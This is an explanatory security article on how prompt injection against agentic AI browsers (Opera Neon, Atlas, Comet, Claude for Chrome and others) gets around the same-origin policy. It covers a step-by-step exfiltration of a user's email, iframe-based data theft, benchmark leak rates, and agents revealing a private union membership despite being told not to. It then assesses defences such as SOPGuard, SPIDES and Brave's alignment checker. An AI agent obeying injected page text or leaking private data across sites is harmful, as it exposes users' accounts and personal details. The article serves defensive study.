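Chaikin and Sahib concluded more from their attacks than that three products had flaws. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib wrote that the same-origin policy becomes "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a page's instructions, and in October they called it "irrelevant". Their argument runs as follows:

1. The same-origin policy restrains only scripts.
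2. An AI agent is not a script. It opens pages as the user, with the user's logged-in sessions.
3. Text on a page can steer the agent.
4. Whoever writes that text can therefore reach data on other sites through the agent.

How far AI agents defeat the rules that keep websites apart depends on the browser. Browsers differ in how easily page text can steer the agent and in which pages the agent can read.

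### A leak that breaks no rule

In the attack on Opera Neon, the user's email address travelled from the Opera account page to the attacker's server. The same-origin policy had no reason to stop it at any point:

| Step | What happens | Why the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the attacker's page | Neon sends the page's HTML to the model | The browser reads the page itself, and no script requests data |
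| The assistant opens the account page | The browser sends the user's cookies, and the site returns the user's details | Opening a site is an ordinary action that the user could take |
| The assistant copies the email address | The harness passes the page's text to the model | The harness belongs to the browser, not to a web page |
| The assistant opens an address on the attacker's site that contains the email address | The request delivers the email address to the attacker's server | Any page may be opened from any other, and the policy does not check what an address contains |

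A script on the attacker's page could have requested the account page, but the browser would not have let it read the response. In the attack, the email address passed through the model's prompt, where nothing separated content from the two origins.

Iqbal calls an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Iqbal adds that agents weaken two other protections. Websites strip executable code from users' comments, but an injection in plain English contains no code to strip. Browsers require a user to click before certain sensitive operations, on the assumption that a person is looking at the page.

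### Is the policy "irrelevant"?

Taken literally, Brave's word is too strong. The same-origin policy still stops ordinary scripts in an agentic browser, including those on malicious pages, from reading data on other sites. Brave's attacks relied on deceiving the assistant because a script on another site couldn't read a user's Gmail directly.

Brave's claim is more accurate about what happens after an injection succeeds. If the agent can open any site and send data anywhere, the same-origin policy does nothing to protect the data that passes through the agent. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) says that in such browsers the policy's strength is "reduced to the strength of the agent's defenses against prompt injections". A rule that browsers enforce in code then depends on a model's judgement, which can vary from one attempt to the next.

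### The University of Washington's test of seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. Their test pages were on two domains and contained harmless facts, such as which animals a fictional Alice liked. Some pages embedded another page in an iframe. The researchers asked each browser's agent about the outer page and checked whether it also used the contents of the iframe.

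They also tested whether each agent would type into a page when the user asked, and whether it would do so when the user told it to follow the page's instructions:

| Browser | Read frames from another origin | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page gave the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
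| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four browsers that read frames from another origin gave attackers a way around the same-origin policy. On Atlas, the researchers used it to steal data from start to finish. The attacker's page embedded a page from another origin and contained instructions to include that page's contents in any summary, then type the summary into a form that submitted itself. When the user asked for a summary, the form sent the embedded page's contents to the attacker.

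The attack also worked in the other, more realistic direction, with a malicious frame stealing data from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that sites with private data often block other sites from framing them, or load in those frames without the user's login. But webmail that carries advertisements puts third-party content inside a page that contains private data.

The researchers found suitable conditions in Chrome, Claude and Comet but no working injection. However, they did not try to develop sophisticated injections, and LayerX's puzzle attack had made both Comet and the Claude extension leak credentials. OpenAI declined the Atlas report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The objection has some merit, at least for the test of page instructions, because a user who tells an agent to obey a page makes the attacker's task much easier.

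Some agents could do more than read frames. Claude for Chrome could run new JavaScript inside a page, even in a frame from another origin, and read passwords that appeared on screen as dots. Copilot ignored frames but freely read other open tabs. When asked near the end of the tests which animals Alice liked, Comet listed animals from pages it had visited earlier on different domains.

The safer browsers were also less capable. Leo could not type into pages in these tests, so we can infer little from its good results about Brave's separate AI browsing feature. The University of Washington discloses that Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while the researchers' project page advises only caution.

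### SOPBench: how often agents leak what they have seen

Wang and colleagues measured how often data crosses origins. Their benchmark, SOPBench, uses a source page that contains private information and a sink page where that information could leak. It has ten kinds of source, such as banking, email and pharmacy pages, and five kinds of sink: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all the pages are synthetic, so the tests exposed no real accounts.

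In each run, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on the source page, and the private data enters the agent's history as it works. The user then gives it another ordinary task, such as replying to a comment, on the sink page, where an attacker has planted instructions to post the private data. Wang and colleagues count a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

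They ran three open-source browsers 100 times on each of the 50 pairings of source and sink. Comet and Atlas required manual work, so they got only three runs per pairing. Adding up the published results over the ten kinds of source gives 30 runs for each kind of sink:

| Sink page | Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 | 17 | 11 |
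| Discord | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| GitHub | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Reddit | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Google Forms | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Total leaks in 150 runs | 99 | 92 | 100 |

The totals, between 61% and 67%, are more informative than any single pairing. Atlas leaked airline data to GitHub in none of three runs, but an agent that leaks half the time would produce that result one time in eight. Agents leaked data to Google Forms most often, probably because forms are meant to be filled in and the attacker could control the whole form.

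In SOPBench, the agent has already seen the private data, and the attacker only has to make it write the data down. Brave's attacks also had to send the agent to an account page or inbox to fetch the data, so the SOPBench results don't show how often Brave's attacks would succeed. A browser that erased the agent's history between sites could do well on SOPBench and still be open to Brave's attacks.

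Wang and colleagues also found a leak rate of 100% with no attacker in one narrow setting. They embedded a private page in an iframe on the sink page and asked BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box. The agent included the private page every time. The researchers saw no leaks when it visited the two pages one after the other without injected text. The iframe setup is unusual because many private pages cannot be framed with the user's login. The user had also arguably asked for the frame's contents.

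Agents can also leak private facts from one site to another through the choices they make. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents read a private fact on one site and then complete a task on another, after the user had told them not to reveal personal details. In one scenario, the agent read that the user belonged to a trade union, then registered the user for an event on a site that offered registration through several organisations, including that union, or through none. Agents that had read the membership record chose the union in 90.3% of sessions, which revealed the membership to the event's site. Across 20 scenarios and six models, agents gave away the private fact in 61.1% of sessions. No page contained an attack, and the same-origin policy worked correctly throughout.

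### Brave's remedies and Willison's objection

Brave proposed four remedies in August, and in October it added that agents should open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks them to.

Willison's objection is that a model cannot reliably keep the user's instructions apart from page content. One answer is to enforce the separation outside the model. Willison's preferred example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Sahib said Brave knew about. It builds on a pattern in which one model plans and acts but leaves reading untrusted text to a second model that cannot act. The first model handles the second's results through placeholders, without seeing what they contain.

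This is harder in a browser than in many other programs. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that an email tool has one clear effect, whereas a browser's click tool may follow a link or delete an account. A page may also mix the site's own buttons with strangers' reviews, and the browser has no built-in record of which is which.

Among Brave's other proposals, a check against the user's request could have stopped Neon's assistant from opening the account page during the attack, because it didn't need that page to summarize another one. Isolation would have left the assistant logged out on that page. User confirmation is less certain to have helped, because the assistant sent the data by opening a link, which looks like ordinary browsing.

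### SOPGuard: labelling data with its origin

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommended extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which does this, and added it to BrowserOS. SOPGuard follows data instead of looking for malicious text, which detectors often miss. For example, Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the attacked pages in SOPBench, depending on the sink.

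SOPGuard works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database with a label giving the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard has the model identify which stored items it used. The new item receives all of their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels and compares them with that page's origin.
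4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows the user both origins. The agent types the text only if the user approves.

Suppose an agent has read a bank balance and a calendar entry, and combines them in a note. The note's labels are:

`labels(note) = labels(balance) ∪ labels(calendar entry)`

The symbol ∪ means that the note gets the labels of both items. If the agent tries to post the note on Reddit, neither label matches Reddit's origin, so the user sees a warning. Labelling every output with every page in the agent's history would be simpler, but it would cause many false alarms.

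With SOPGuard, the violation rate on SOPBench fell to zero. Running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%, and the agent completed tasks about as well as before. Wang and colleagues then tried injections that told the model to name the wrong source for its text. These raised the violation rate only slightly, but they exploit a weakness in SOPGuard, which assigns some labels using a model that reads the attacker's text.

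The result also doesn't cover some kinds of leak. Wang and colleagues describe the check for tools that type into a page, and their benchmark measures data written there. The October attacks on Comet and Fellou and the one on Neon sent data in a web address instead. The union member's affiliation leaked through which registration option was chosen, so there was no typed text to check.

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. An agent can leak data within one origin, for instance by posting a user's private account details in a public comment on the same site. Many legitimate tasks also move data between origins, including 22 of the 56 harmless tasks in their benchmark. When they assumed that an attacker could dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard.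 Their test is much harsher than SOPBench and includes attacks within one origin, which SOPGuard was never meant to stop.

Their alternative, SPIDES, uses labels that mark individual parts of a page as trusted or untrusted, and public or private. It blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks. But it depends on website owners to supply the labels, and Iqbal observes that sites are slow to adopt even established security mechanisms.

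SOPGuard's biggest practical problem may be that it depends on the user. Each legitimate transfer between sites can trigger a warning, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people stop paying attention to frequent warnings. During a long task, a user may therefore approve a transfer that an attacker's injection caused.

### What Brave built for itself

Brave's announcement of its AI browsing feature allows a comparison between its advice to competitors and its own product:

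| Brave's advice in 2025 | Brave's AI browsing |
|---|---|
| Separate the user's instructions from page content | A second model, the alignment checker, does not directly receive page content, but the model doing the task does |
| Check actions against the user's request | The alignment checker compares them |
| Always ask before sensitive actions | The browser asks when the alignment checker flags an action |
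| Isolate agentic browsing | The agent has a separate profile with its own cookies and stored data |
| Start only when the user asks | The user must switch the feature on and start it manually |

Brave followed its advice on isolation more closely than its other advice. By default, an injected instruction to open the user's email leads to a login page instead of an inbox. This protection does not depend on a model recognising the attack.

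The alignment checker is weaker. It receives the user's request and the task model's response, so hidden text on a page cannot reach it directly. But Brave acknowledges that a page could cause the task model to produce a response that misleads the checker. The announcement gives no figures for how often the checker catches an attack.

Brave shipped weaker confirmation rules than it had recommended. In August it wrote that sending an email should always require the user's approval, regardless of the agent's plan. Its own browser requires approval only when the checker detects a problem. Brave decided against asking for permission on each site because repeated prompts teach people to ignore them. That is a good reason not to ask everywhere, but it does not rule out always requiring approval for a few serious actions.

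Google's design for Chrome comes closer to such a rule. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how the agent asks the user to confirm before it visits a site on a list of sensitive ones or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before making purchases or sending messages. Chrome has its own checking model and limits the agent to origins relevant to the task. It also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, which targets the method Brave used to send out data in October.

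But Chrome's limits on origins have gaps. About two months after Parker's article, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins. Iqbal found that browsers attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site the user is visiting, because scripts from other companies insert them directly into the page. A filter based on origins would treat those elements as the site's own.

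Brave isolates its agent in a separate profile without the user's logins. The agent can compare prices or research a topic there, but it cannot answer email or work in an online account until the user logs in. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data persist after the window closes. If a tester logs in to Gmail there, the agent could have access to the inbox from the start of a later task, as Comet and Fellou did in Brave's attacks. On the same page, Brave tells testers to avoid sensitive tasks.
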